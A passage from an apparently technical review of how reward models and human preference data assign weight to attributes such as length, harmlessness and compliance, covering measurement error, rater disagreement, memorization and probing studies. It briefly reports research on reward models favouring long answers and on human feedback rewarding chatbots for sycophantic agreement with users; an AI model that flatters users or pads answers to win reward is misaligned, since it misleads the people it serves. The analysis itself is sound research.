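People tend to read a weight on length causally, as how much a rater's choice would change if a response were longer but otherwise the same. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the conditions that recorded choices must meet to support that reading. Nothing unrecorded may influence both which pairs a rater sees and which responses she chooses, and every combination of attributes must be possible in the data. If longer responses were always more correct, no amount of data could separate the two weights. A strong but imperfect correlation only makes the estimates less precise, provided the researcher measures both attributes accurately.

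That condition usually fails, because a computer can count words exactly but quality needs a judge. Let Q be A's lead over B in quality and L its lead in length, each with a variance of 1, and let their correlation be 0.6. The rater cares only about quality, so her view of the gap is simply Q. The researcher does not see Q but has a rating M = Q + e, where e is independent noise with a variance of 1. A linear regression of the rater's view on M and L finds the weights that solve

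2 × b_M + 0.6 × b_L = 1

0.6 × b_M + 1 × b_L = 0.6

The numbers on the left are the variances of M and L and their covariance, and those on the right are their covariances with Q. The solution is b_M = 0.64/1.64 = 0.39 and b_L = 0.60/1.64 = 0.37. Length gets almost as much weight as measured quality, although the rater gives it none. It helps the prediction because longer responses tend to be better in ways that the rating missed. (With choices instead of the rater's exact view, a logistic regression would shrink both weights by about another 5% and leave their ratio almost unchanged.)

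The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of noise.

| Noise variance in the quality rating | Weight on measured quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

When a control variable is measured imperfectly, false findings become more common as the dataset grows, because a large sample makes even a small misattribution statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat drove both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. When they controlled for people's ratings of the heat instead of the recorded temperature, ice cream sales still appeared to predict the deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulations. They also considered a case with modest correlations of 0.2 and a reliability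 of 0.8, which psychologists consider acceptable. There they expected a false finding 25% of the time with 30,000 observations, and preference datasets are often larger than that.

Westfall and Yarkoni also found that the error rate peaks when reliability is moderate. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* derived the bias without assuming that both variables are equally reliable, and concluded that its apparent rise and fall with reliability is an artefact. In the table, where length has no measurement error, the false weight rises steadily with the noise.

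Averaging four independent ratings of each response would cut the noise variance from 1 to 0.25 and the false weight on length from 0.37 to 0.17. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error and correct for it. Both remedies assume that the errors are unrelated to length. If the judge is a language model that rates long responses too highly, its repeated ratings will all contain that error. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar favour targeted interventions, which change one attribute on purpose so that the analysis no longer depends on the correlations in the data.

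They also show why a single weight may misrepresent what people prefer. In their example, people want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing, and dislike responses that are too long or too short for the task. A single weight on length would then depend on the mix of tasks and on whether most responses in the dataset were too long or too short.

### Raters who disagree

Suppose 80% of raters give length a weight of +1 and the other 20% give it a weight of −1. If two responses differ by one unit of length and by nothing else, the longer one wins with probability

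0.8 × σ(1) + 0.2 × σ(−1) = 0.639

The fitted weight is the log-odds of 0.639, which is 0.57. Nobody in the pool has this weight, and it is slightly below the pool's average of 0.6. It also depends on how much the responses in each pair differ. The fitted weight per unit would be 0.49 if they differed by two units and 0.33 if they differed by four.

A minority's strong preferences can even give the fitted weight the opposite sign from the average weight. If the 20% had a weight of −5, the average weight would be −0.2, but the longer response would still win 58.6% of the time and the fitted weight would be +0.35. A rater who detests long answers can reject them only once per comparison, and a rater who mildly dislikes them rejects them nearly as often. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this information is lost because the logistic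 curve bends. Populations with different average preferences can produce identical win rates, and only a linear relation between preference and probability would prevent this.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat disagreement as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is hidden context, and so are her mood and the instructions she received. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule:

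Borda count of A = average, over all responses B, of the share of choices that favour A over B

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give every response its own score. Halpern and colleagues give a short version. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its opponents, equals the actual average. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so ranking by score and ranking by average win rate give the same order.

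Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with an assistant that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The few who need the grants benefit greatly from hearing about them. Mentioning the grants therefore has the higher average benefit but the lower Borda count. The two rankings agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. They prove that without such an assumption, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

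The Borda count also depends on which responses the developers included. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against both B and C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so it scores higher than A even though most raters prefer A. Without C, A would score higher. If A is a short answer and B a long one, raters' apparent preference for length depends on whether the dataset includes C.

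An attribute analysis fits all the pairs with one short list of weights instead of giving each response its own score, and this can cause a more basic failure. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. The weights that best fit the other comparisons can rank that pair in the wrong order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested for hidden context in hh-rlhf, where crowdworkers judged some pairs of responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Their model predicts a mean and a variance for each response's value instead of a single score. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in value when they trained the model on the helpfulness pairs, 77% on the harmlessness pairs and 53% on both together. They also trained ordinary reward models and tested them on prompts designed to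 trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. A weight on harmlessness from the combined data therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind Anthropic included, as well as on what the crowdworkers wanted.

Attribute weights can also be biased when raters write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider medical experts who ask specialised questions, receive technical answers and like them. The weight on technical detail for such questions then reflects the experts' taste, and a reward model would wrongly apply it to a layperson who asked the same thing. hh-rlhf could have this problem because its crowdworkers wrote their own prompts. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove this bias, as would recording the relevant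 facts about each rater and analysing the groups separately.

Raters often disagree. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two experts judging the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. A standard reward model does not represent this disagreement separately. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out assumptions under which all the randomness in the Bradley–Terry model comes from differences between raters, each of whom would always make the same choice on a given pair. A 60% win rate for A might therefore mean that every rater leans slightly towards A, or that 60% of raters firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B.

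Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, note that the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together. Models that add a separate spread for each response have another identification problem, because multiplying every mean and spread by the same factor leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Fang and colleagues proved that two extra labels per response solve this problem, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. In their experiments, these labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so the scale came from those models and not from the raters.

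### Attention and defaults

A rater can care about an attribute and fail to notice it, as in the example of the Berlin Wall. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by splitting the log-odds of a choice into two parts:

log-odds that A wins = default + attention × (A's reward − B's reward)

The reward is the value the rater would give a response after considering everything relevant. Attention is a multiplier of zero or more that can differ from pair to pair. The default is a tendency to pick one response for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as its being longer or looking more familiar.

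Xing's non-identification proposition is that any set of choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with any rewards and any attention multipliers, given suitable defaults. If a rater chooses A over B 60% of the time, the log-odds is 0.41. She may think A is better by 0.41 and look carefully, think A is better by 4.1 and notice only a tenth of the difference, or think B is better by 1 and have a default of 1.41 in favour of A. Assuming there are no defaults rules out only the last explanation, because any rewards that rank each pair in the same order as the majority of choices would still fit, with suitable attention. Attribute weights are ambiguous in the same way, so a weight of 0.2 on correctness could come from a rater who cares little about correctness or from one who cares five times as much but rarely checks it.

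Uneven attention can also lead a model to rank responses in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters easily see the flaw in C when they compare it with B, but the other differences are hard to spot. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60%, and B beats C 88%. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry model scores B highest because B has the higher Borda count, with an average win rate of 64% compared with A's 60%.

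Some of these distortions can be detected. If a single score per item explained the choices, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) would add up to zero. Xing checked this on 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Single scores left 4.2% of the variation unexplained. Chance alone would be expected to produce 2.5%, and would rarely produce as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008). This is weak evidence for the role of attention, because pooling different voters and prompts can produce the same pattern, and the result weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. The test cannot detect a consistent bias towards long answers, because such a bias acts as an addition to each response's score, which the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly.

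Xing proposes recording data about how people judge, such as their response times, as well as what they choose. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters knew how much closer one bar was, Xing could measure how strongly each person's choices responded to that difference, and found that the strength varied sixfold between people. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time therefore gave some information about the size of the difference, whereas a single choice gave almost none. Eye movements also predicted choices, although people may look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it. Response times may be less informative about chatbot answers, which are much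 harder to judge than angles.

Researchers could test whether raters overlook errors by giving a random half of them a fact-check of both responses. If the weight on correctness were higher in that group, the lower weight in the other group would partly reflect errors that raters had missed. This assumes that the fact-check does not persuade raters that correctness should matter more.

### Preferences that go together

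Even a complete set of win rates does not reveal whether the people who like one long answer also like others. This matters because a taste for length is a priority only if it is consistent. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) studied the probit model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model in which the values that raters place on responses follow a normal distribution and may be correlated. They proved that with three or more responses, infinitely many sets of averages and correlations give the same pairwise win rates. The clearest case is when all the averages are equal, since every pair then splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

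For example, suppose two populations of raters judge the same two long answers and one short one. In the first, how much a rater likes one answer is independent of how much they like the others. In the second, half the raters prefer both long answers to the short one, and half prefer the short one. Every pairwise comparison is 50–50 in both populations, so the label weight on length is zero. But if raters pick the best of all three, the short answer wins a third of the time in the first population and about half the time in the second, because the raters who prefer long answers split their votes between two.

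Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three choices are enough to recover the averages and correlations in the probit model, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, similarly argue that learning from raters with unrecorded differences requires preferences among three options rather than two. Developers could instead keep pairwise choices but link those made by the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the mix of rater types under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. Many developers could make these links possible with little effort by releasing anonymous rater identifiers.

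### Probabilities and verdicts

Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time, and a reward model has learned this exactly. The model is calibrated, meaning that responses it gives a 60% chance of winning do win 60% of the time. It scores the longer response 0.41 higher in every pair, so it ranks the longer response first 100% of the time, while raters choose it only 60% of the time. But the weight on length is 0.41 for both, so the model has not amplified the raters' preference.

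Other attributes also vary in real data, which reduces the exaggeration. If those attributes add a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 to the log-odds, the raters choose the longer response in 58% of pairs and the same faithful model scores it higher in 66%.

Counting wins can also miss real amplification. In the first example, doubling the model's weight on length would leave the count at 100%. Gelman, Hill and Vehtari (2020), in the textbook *Regression and Other Stories*, describe a similar case with two models that predict a disease. One gives everyone the same low probability, and the other gives some people a probability as high as 40%. Neither gives anyone a probability above 50%, so both predict "no disease" for everybody and have the same error rate, although the second is much more informative.

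Any measure of amplification that compares a model's wins with the raters' percentages has this flaw. The skew rate, the share of pairs in which a reward model prefers the version with more of some feature, counts wins, so it needs a matching count for people. A fair comparison uses either the model's average predicted probability and the share of raters who chose the longer response, or the model's verdict and the majority verdict on each pair. The second option requires enough raters per pair to establish what the majority prefers. AI judges that return only a verdict cause the same problem. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes a way to train them to report a probability instead, using a reward that is highest on average when the reported probability matches the true share of people who prefer a response.

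Developers sometimes collect several choices per pair and keep only the majority's before training begins. If each of three raters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the longer response, the majority chooses it 64.8% of the time, and the label weight rises from 0.41 to 0.61. It rises further with more raters per pair. Halpern and colleagues note that this step also changes the voting rule, from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Even if a model learns the majority labels perfectly, it can therefore have a larger length weight than the individual raters' choices support, a problem developers can avoid by keeping those individual choices.

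Training a chatbot on the scores has a similar effect. With the penalty β described earlier, ideal training multiplies the odds of a response by exp(score/β). If a chatbot was equally likely to write either of two responses, and the longer one scores 0.41 higher, a β of 1 raises the longer one's probability to 60%, and a β of 0.1 raises it to 98%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research for the claim that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data. So a chatbot's answers could become much longer even if the reward model's weight on length matched the label weight.

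## Relating a finished model's scores and internal states to attributes

Most reward models have no attribute heads or gating weights. They output a single number, so finding out what it depends on means analysing the model after training. Researchers have regressed scores on labelled attributes, compared how models treat pairs they have and have not trained on, and trained probes on models' internal states. These methods are mostly observational, because researchers analyse existing responses instead of changing one attribute at a time. A result can therefore show that longer responses get higher scores without showing that length is the cause.

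### Regressing scores on attributes

For *SEAL*, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label every conversation in hh-rlhf for 19 features, nearly all of them yes-or-no properties of the last response. Two were "target features", helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and creativity, were "spoiler features", which a model might learn to reward by accident. They then fitted this equation to a reward model's scores:

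score = α + β₁ × (feature 1 present) + β₂ × (feature 2 present) + … + error

Each pair of responses has its own constant, the fixed effect α. With two responses per pair, this gives the same weights as regressing the difference in scores on the difference in features. Any amount that the model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt therefore cancels out. A pair also gives no direct information about a feature that both responses have or both lack. GPT-4 Turbo gave the two responses identical helpfulness and harmlessness labels in 73% of pairs, so the weights on these two target features depend mainly on the other 27%.

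Revel and colleagues ran the regression on two models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, both built on a language model with 435 million parameters. The earlier model was trained on three datasets of answers, summaries and instructions, and the later one was also trained on hh-rlhf. The table gives some of the weights and how often each feature occurred in the responses that raters chose and rejected.

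| Feature | Weight before hh-rlhf | Weight after hh-rlhf | Share of chosen responses | Share of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 | 32.4% | 26.6% |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 | 87.3% | 79.8% |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

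The later model also agreed with the raters more often, scoring the chosen response higher in 74% of pairs compared with 57% for the earlier one. It gained agreement on 26% of pairs and lost it on 8%.

A regression on the later model alone would not reveal where its weights came from. The two models share a base model and three training datasets, but only the later one was also trained on hh-rlhf. That dataset probably caused the rise of 2.94 in the harmlessness weight, provided that OpenAssistant changed nothing else between the two. A difference in units cannot explain the rise, because the weight went from negative to positive. The later model's eloquence weight of 0.81 need not have come from hh-rlhf's raters, since the earlier model already had a weight of 1.40 without training on any of their choices.

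### The missing regression on raters' choices

Running the same analysis on the raters' choices instead of the model's scores would show whether 2.09 accurately reflects the raters' priorities. Revel and colleagues did not do this. They report only how often each feature appears in chosen and rejected responses, which is not enough to calculate a label weight but is enough to put a limit on it.

Let a be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response is harmless, and b the share in which only the rejected response is. If harmlessness were the only attribute in the regression, its label weight would be log(a/b). The table shows that a exceeds b by 4.7 percentage points. Only 5.8% of chosen responses were harmful, so b can be at most 5.8%. At that maximum, a is 10.5% and the label weight is log(10.5/5.8), or 0.59. A smaller b gives a larger weight, such as 2.09 if a is about 5.4% and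 b about 0.7%. The published figures are therefore compatible with a model that matched the raters' weight on harmlessness, more than tripled it, or understated it.

The model's weight on refusal rose to 0.61, although raters chose refusals exactly as often as they rejected them. This does not necessarily mean that the model departed from its raters, because the regression holds helpfulness constant and GPT-4 Turbo probably labelled many refusals unhelpful. If raters still chose refusals half the time, they may well have seen something in their favour, and a regression on their choices could also give refusal a positive weight. The same caution applies to coherence, which has a negative weight in the model although it was more common in chosen responses.

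Revel and colleagues used the raters' labels in a regression that predicts when the model disagrees with the raters. Disagreement was more likely when the rejected response was eloquent, helpful or harmless, and they suggest that the model may be correctly rewarding good qualities in responses that raters rejected. However, this pattern does not show whether the model is faithful, because noisy choices by the raters would produce it even if the model had exactly the right weights.

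The labels are also uncertain. When two smaller language models labelled a random 1% of the dataset, their labels largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less on helpfulness. Some of the labels for eloquence and sentiment were uncorrelated. The fall from 1.40 to 0.81 is therefore in the weight on whatever GPT-4 Turbo labels as eloquent. Length was not among the 19 features, so if GPT-4 Turbo tends to label longer responses as eloquent or helpful, part of the weight on those features is really a weight on length.

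### What reward models generalise and what they memorise

Revel and colleagues analysed scores for largely the same pairs that the later model had trained on. Such scores mix general tendencies with whatever the model memorised about individual pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two with a measure called counterfactual memorization:

memorization = (probability given to the rater's choice when the pair is in the training data) − (probability given to it when the pair is left out)

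Suppose a model gives the chosen response a 95% chance of winning if it was trained on the pair, but 40% if it wasn't. Memorization is the difference, 0.55. For a pair the model would have predicted well anyway, with a 95% chance after training on it and 90% without, memorization is 0.05.

They estimated both probabilities by training the same reward model, built on Llama-3.2-1B, on 25 different subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from five. They left out all of a rater's pairs together, so that a model could not learn that person's tastes from their other choices. They did this for two datasets, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 chatbots. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs from raters in India and the United States, and one language model wrote all the responses.

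Next, they described each response with 84 features, covering its length and complexity, emotional tone, politeness, and behaviour such as complying or refusing. They added facts recorded in the datasets, including which chatbot wrote the response, who rated it and the "user margin", meaning how strongly people preferred the chosen response. They then trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' probabilities from the differences in these features, and used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction among the features. Roughly, SHAP measures how much revealing a feature's value changes a prediction, averaged over the possible orders of revealing the features.

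The table shows the average size of each group's influence, ignoring its direction.

| Feature group | PRISM, trained pairs | PRISM, unseen pairs | Community Alignment, trained pairs | Community Alignment, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| User margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Rater's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
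| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

On PRISM, the features explained 56% of the variation in the probabilities for trained pairs and 52% for unseen pairs. On Community Alignment, they explained 63% and 38%.

The identity of the chatbot was the strongest predictor on PRISM, although the reward models never saw the chatbots' names and could infer them only from style. When a response from a generally high-scoring chatbot lost, the reward models predicted the choice much worse if they had not trained on that pair. Verhoeven and colleagues regard this as a shortcut that has little to do with human preference. But in their results, the reward models also ranked the 21 chatbots much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85, so a chatbot's style may stand in for real differences in quality that the 84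 features miss. Under either interpretation, omitting the chatbot's identity can distort an attribute analysis. If people prefer certain chatbots that also write long answers, a regression without identity will attribute some of the chatbots' influence to length.

User margin, the gap between a person's ratings of two responses, mattered far more for pairs the reward models had trained on than for unseen pairs. On PRISM, where people rated each response from 1 to 100, the models predicted large-margin choices much better after training on them. On unseen pairs, the margin made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization, since a model would do better to memorize the close and difficult cases. The PRISM training formula included the margins, which could have produced some of the effect, but the effect also appeared on Community Alignment,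 where the formula did not include them. A reward model may therefore reproduce a strong preference in its training data without having learned which attributes made it strong.

### Length and compliance on unseen pairs

Length and complexity had at least twice as much influence on unseen pairs as on trained ones. The reward models predicted unseen choices well when the rater had picked the longer or more complex response, and had to memorise many of the choices where the rater had picked the shorter or simpler one. In a separate analysis of PRISM, which used features learned from the text instead of a fixed list, the chosen responses in heavily memorised pairs tended to be very short, sometimes a single word. Differences between chatbots cannot fully explain the influence of length, because length also mattered in Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the responses.

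Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models overgeneralise from length. This differs from amplification, and even a perfectly faithful model would produce the pattern. The faithful model from the earlier example has learned that raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time. On unseen pairs, it gives the chosen response a probability of 60% when the longer one won and 40% when the shorter one won. If training on a pair raises both figures to 95%, memorisation, the increase in probability, is 0.35 when the longer response won and 0.55 when the shorter one won. The model therefore memorises more when the shorter response won, and length matters less for trained pairs, although the model's weight on length equals the label weight.

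Compliance followed a similar pattern. Of the behaviours and forms of sycophancy that Verhoeven and colleagues labelled, the most helpful to the reward models' predictions was compliance with the request by the chosen response alone. The models predicted much worse when the rater had preferred a refusal, so they had to memorise those choices. They also had to memorise many choices in favour of responses with disclaimers. OpenAssistant's model, in contrast, had a positive weight on refusal after training on hh-rlhf, where crowdworkers spent part of their time provoking harmful replies. The two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a reward model's treatment of refusals depends heavily on the kinds of requests in its training data.

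In Community Alignment, the rater's background had more influence on unseen pairs than any other group of features. Most of this influence came from raters with at most a secondary education. The reward models were much worse at predicting these raters' choices when they had not trained on those choices. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these raters' English or in the topics they discussed. But almost all of them joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Whatever the cause, the general tendencies of these reward models describe the other raters better than this group.

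These reward models were weak, predicting only 63% of unseen choices on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained them for three passes through the data, although accuracy peaked after one, so the models probably memorised more than a developer's model would. A smaller set of runs on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Each estimate for an unseen pair is noisy because it averages only five models, and Verhoeven and colleagues stress that their results are associations, not causal effects.

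### Reading attributes from internal states

Scores alone often fit several explanations. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reward model scoring two answers to a question about what mitochondria do in a cell. The model gave 1.23 to a short, correct answer and −0.92 to a long, incorrect one. It may have rewarded correctness, penalised length or both.

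They looked for an answer in the model's internal state. The last layer of a typical reward model represents a prompt and response as a list of numbers h, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, w · h. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the same h and predicts a label, such as "verbose" or "succinct":

probabilities of the labels = softmax(h · W)

Researchers freeze the reward model and train only the probe's weights W on labeled responses. They then test the probe on other labeled responses. If it predicts those labels well, h must contain information about the attribute, and researchers say the model encodes it.

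Huo and colleagues built the benchmark MRMBench from six such tasks. The labels for harmlessness come from a safety dataset, and those for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer ratings. The easy version has two labels per attribute and the hard version has three. Each probe trains on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 responses and is tested on about 1,000. The table gives accuracies on the easy version for three reward models: GPM, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters; a baseline built on the same Llama model; and RM-Gemma, which has 2 billion parameters.

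| Attribute | GPM | Llama baseline | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 80.4% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 66.3% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 69.4% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 69.9% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| Complexity | 91.1% | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% | 82.2% |

*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same work, concludes that reward models can effectively capture human preferences. It compares GPM's average of 79.6% with the baseline's 75.2%. But the baseline is also a reward model trained on preference data, so the comparison cannot show how much information the Llama model encoded before preference training.

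Some of the accuracies may also be no better than guessing. UltraRM, which has 13 billion parameters, has almost exactly the same six accuracies as the much smaller RM-Gemma, though in a different order, apparently because the columns are misaligned. On complexity, five of the 16 models score exactly 90.9%. These probes most likely gave every response the more common label. If so, a probe can reach about 91% on complexity and 82% on verbosity without using any information from the reward model, and GPM clearly beats guessing only on harmlessness. The hard version provides slightly more evidence about verbosity. Three models score 62.1%, probably by guessing, and the best scores 66.6%.

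Low accuracy does not show that a model lacks the information either. On the hard version, the probes for four models scored between 17.9% and 21.5% on coherence, well below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. These probes probably failed to train properly, since each was trained for only one pass through its data.

### Encoding, correlation and dependence

Even an excellent probe shows only that a reward model encodes an attribute, not that the model's score correlates with the attribute or depends on it. Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers, C for correctness and L for length. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6 because longer responses in the dataset tend to be more correct. A probe can read length perfectly from L, whatever formula the model uses to compute its score. The table compares three formulas.

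| Score | Correlation between score and length | Change in score if L rises by 1 and C stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60 | 0 |
| C + 0.3 × L | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| C − 0.6 × L | 0 | −0.6 |

The model in the first row gives length no weight, but its score still rises with length across the dataset. The model in the last row penalises length, but its score has no correlation with length because the penalty exactly offsets the advantage that longer responses get from being more correct. Someone looking only at the correlations would wrongly conclude that the first model favours long responses and the last is neutral towards length.

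A regression that included an accurate measure of C would recover the right-hand column. The *SEAL* weights lie between a correlation and this ideal, because the regression adjusts for 19 features but relies on imperfect labels and leaves out length and factual correctness. With a real model, it is hard to change one attribute of a response without changing others, so researchers test whether the score depends on an attribute by rewriting responses as carefully as they can.

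Huo and colleagues also use MRMBench for inference-time probing, which blurs the distinction between encoding and dependence. For each attribute, they cluster labelled responses by internal state and measure how far a new response is from each cluster's centre. They take a short distance to mean that the score relies on that attribute. For example, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb was close to the centres for harmlessness. But the calculation uses only the internal state h, not the weights w that turn h into a score. If every number in w were zero, the model would give all responses the same score, but the distances would not change.

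The distances can still help identify unusual responses. While training a chatbot, Huo and colleagues discarded the responses that were far from every centre. The resulting chatbot beat a reference chatbot in 62.5% of comparisons. The rate was 57.3% with no filtering and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. This suggests that the reward model scores unusual responses less reliably, but not that its scores depend on the six attributes.

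Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs and used each to train a chatbot. For every attribute, the probe's accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with the chatbot's success on that attribute. This, too, is limited evidence that the scores depend on the information the probes detected. Training on more pairs probably improves both the internal states and the scores, so the two would rise together even if the scores did not use that information.

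### Reward models built on sparse features

One way to make dependence visible is to build the score from features that people can interpret. In a standard model, each number in h tends to mix many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a list of numbers like h into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one concept.

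Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM on this idea. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of a Llama model halfway through its layers, using general web text. They then removed the later layers and added one weight for each feature:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z is how strongly a feature is active. The larger version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. Zhang and colleagues froze the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, then trained the weights and the remaining Llama layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. No one had to rate attributes or list them in advance. GPT-4o then described each feature from texts that activated it. The table shows four of the features.

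| GPT-4o's description | Weight | A text that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | The last line of a chemistry calculation |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An invitation to ask further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

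SARM's score depends on these features by construction, so adding 0.0001 to a weight changes the score by exactly 0.0001 × z. The descriptions of the features are less certain. The "ethical considerations" feature responds to a polite closing line that has nothing to do with ethics, so its weight may partly reflect a preference for polite endings. As with gating weights, a feature affects a comparison only if its activity differs between the two responses, so a positive weight on "calculations and programming" does not necessarily mean that anyone prefers answers with calculations.

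Zhang and colleagues also identified the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the better responses to safety-related prompts rose, while scores for all the other responses in the test set barely changed. This confirms that the feature is active mainly in the safe responses and that its weight affects their scores. It does not show that the feature represents safety itself, because a feature for the polite phrasing of refusals could produce the same result.

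SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, so a reward model with readable weights need not be less accurate. SARM's weights are still weak evidence about human raters, because its preference pairs came from the Skywork collection, in which AI models supplied most of the labels.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used sparse features differently. They compared how often each feature was active in chosen and rejected responses, and kept the 128 most skewed towards chosen responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. For every response, they measured how strongly the language model's internal state pointed in the direction of each of these 256 features. A small neural network turned the measurements into a score. This network can combine the measurements in complicated ways, so a feature has no single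 weight, and its effect on the score can depend on the other features.

Their selection method finds features that correlate with the labels, but the score may not depend on those particular features. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the selected directions with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 93.0% on a safety dataset, from 90.2% to 88.0% on attempts to provoke harmful answers, and from 93.6% to 90.7% on truthfulness. Information about which response is better is evidently spread widely through the model's internal state.

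## The weights in the raters' own choices

To tell whether a reward model amplifies a preference for length, we need to know how strong that preference is in the raters' choices. Label weights measure this, because they come from the recorded choices alone. But label weights also depend on which responses the raters saw, what instructions they followed and which judge scored the attributes, so even these weights are only indirect evidence of what raters want.

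### Regression on attribute differences

In an early analysis of this kind, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether human feedback rewards chatbots for agreeing with users. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They scored each comparison +1 if response A had more of the feature, −1 if B did and 0 if they were about equal. A logistic regression of the raters' choices on these scores then gave each feature a label weight. The weight on politeness, for example, describes how raters' choices varied with politeness when the two responses matched on the other 22 features.

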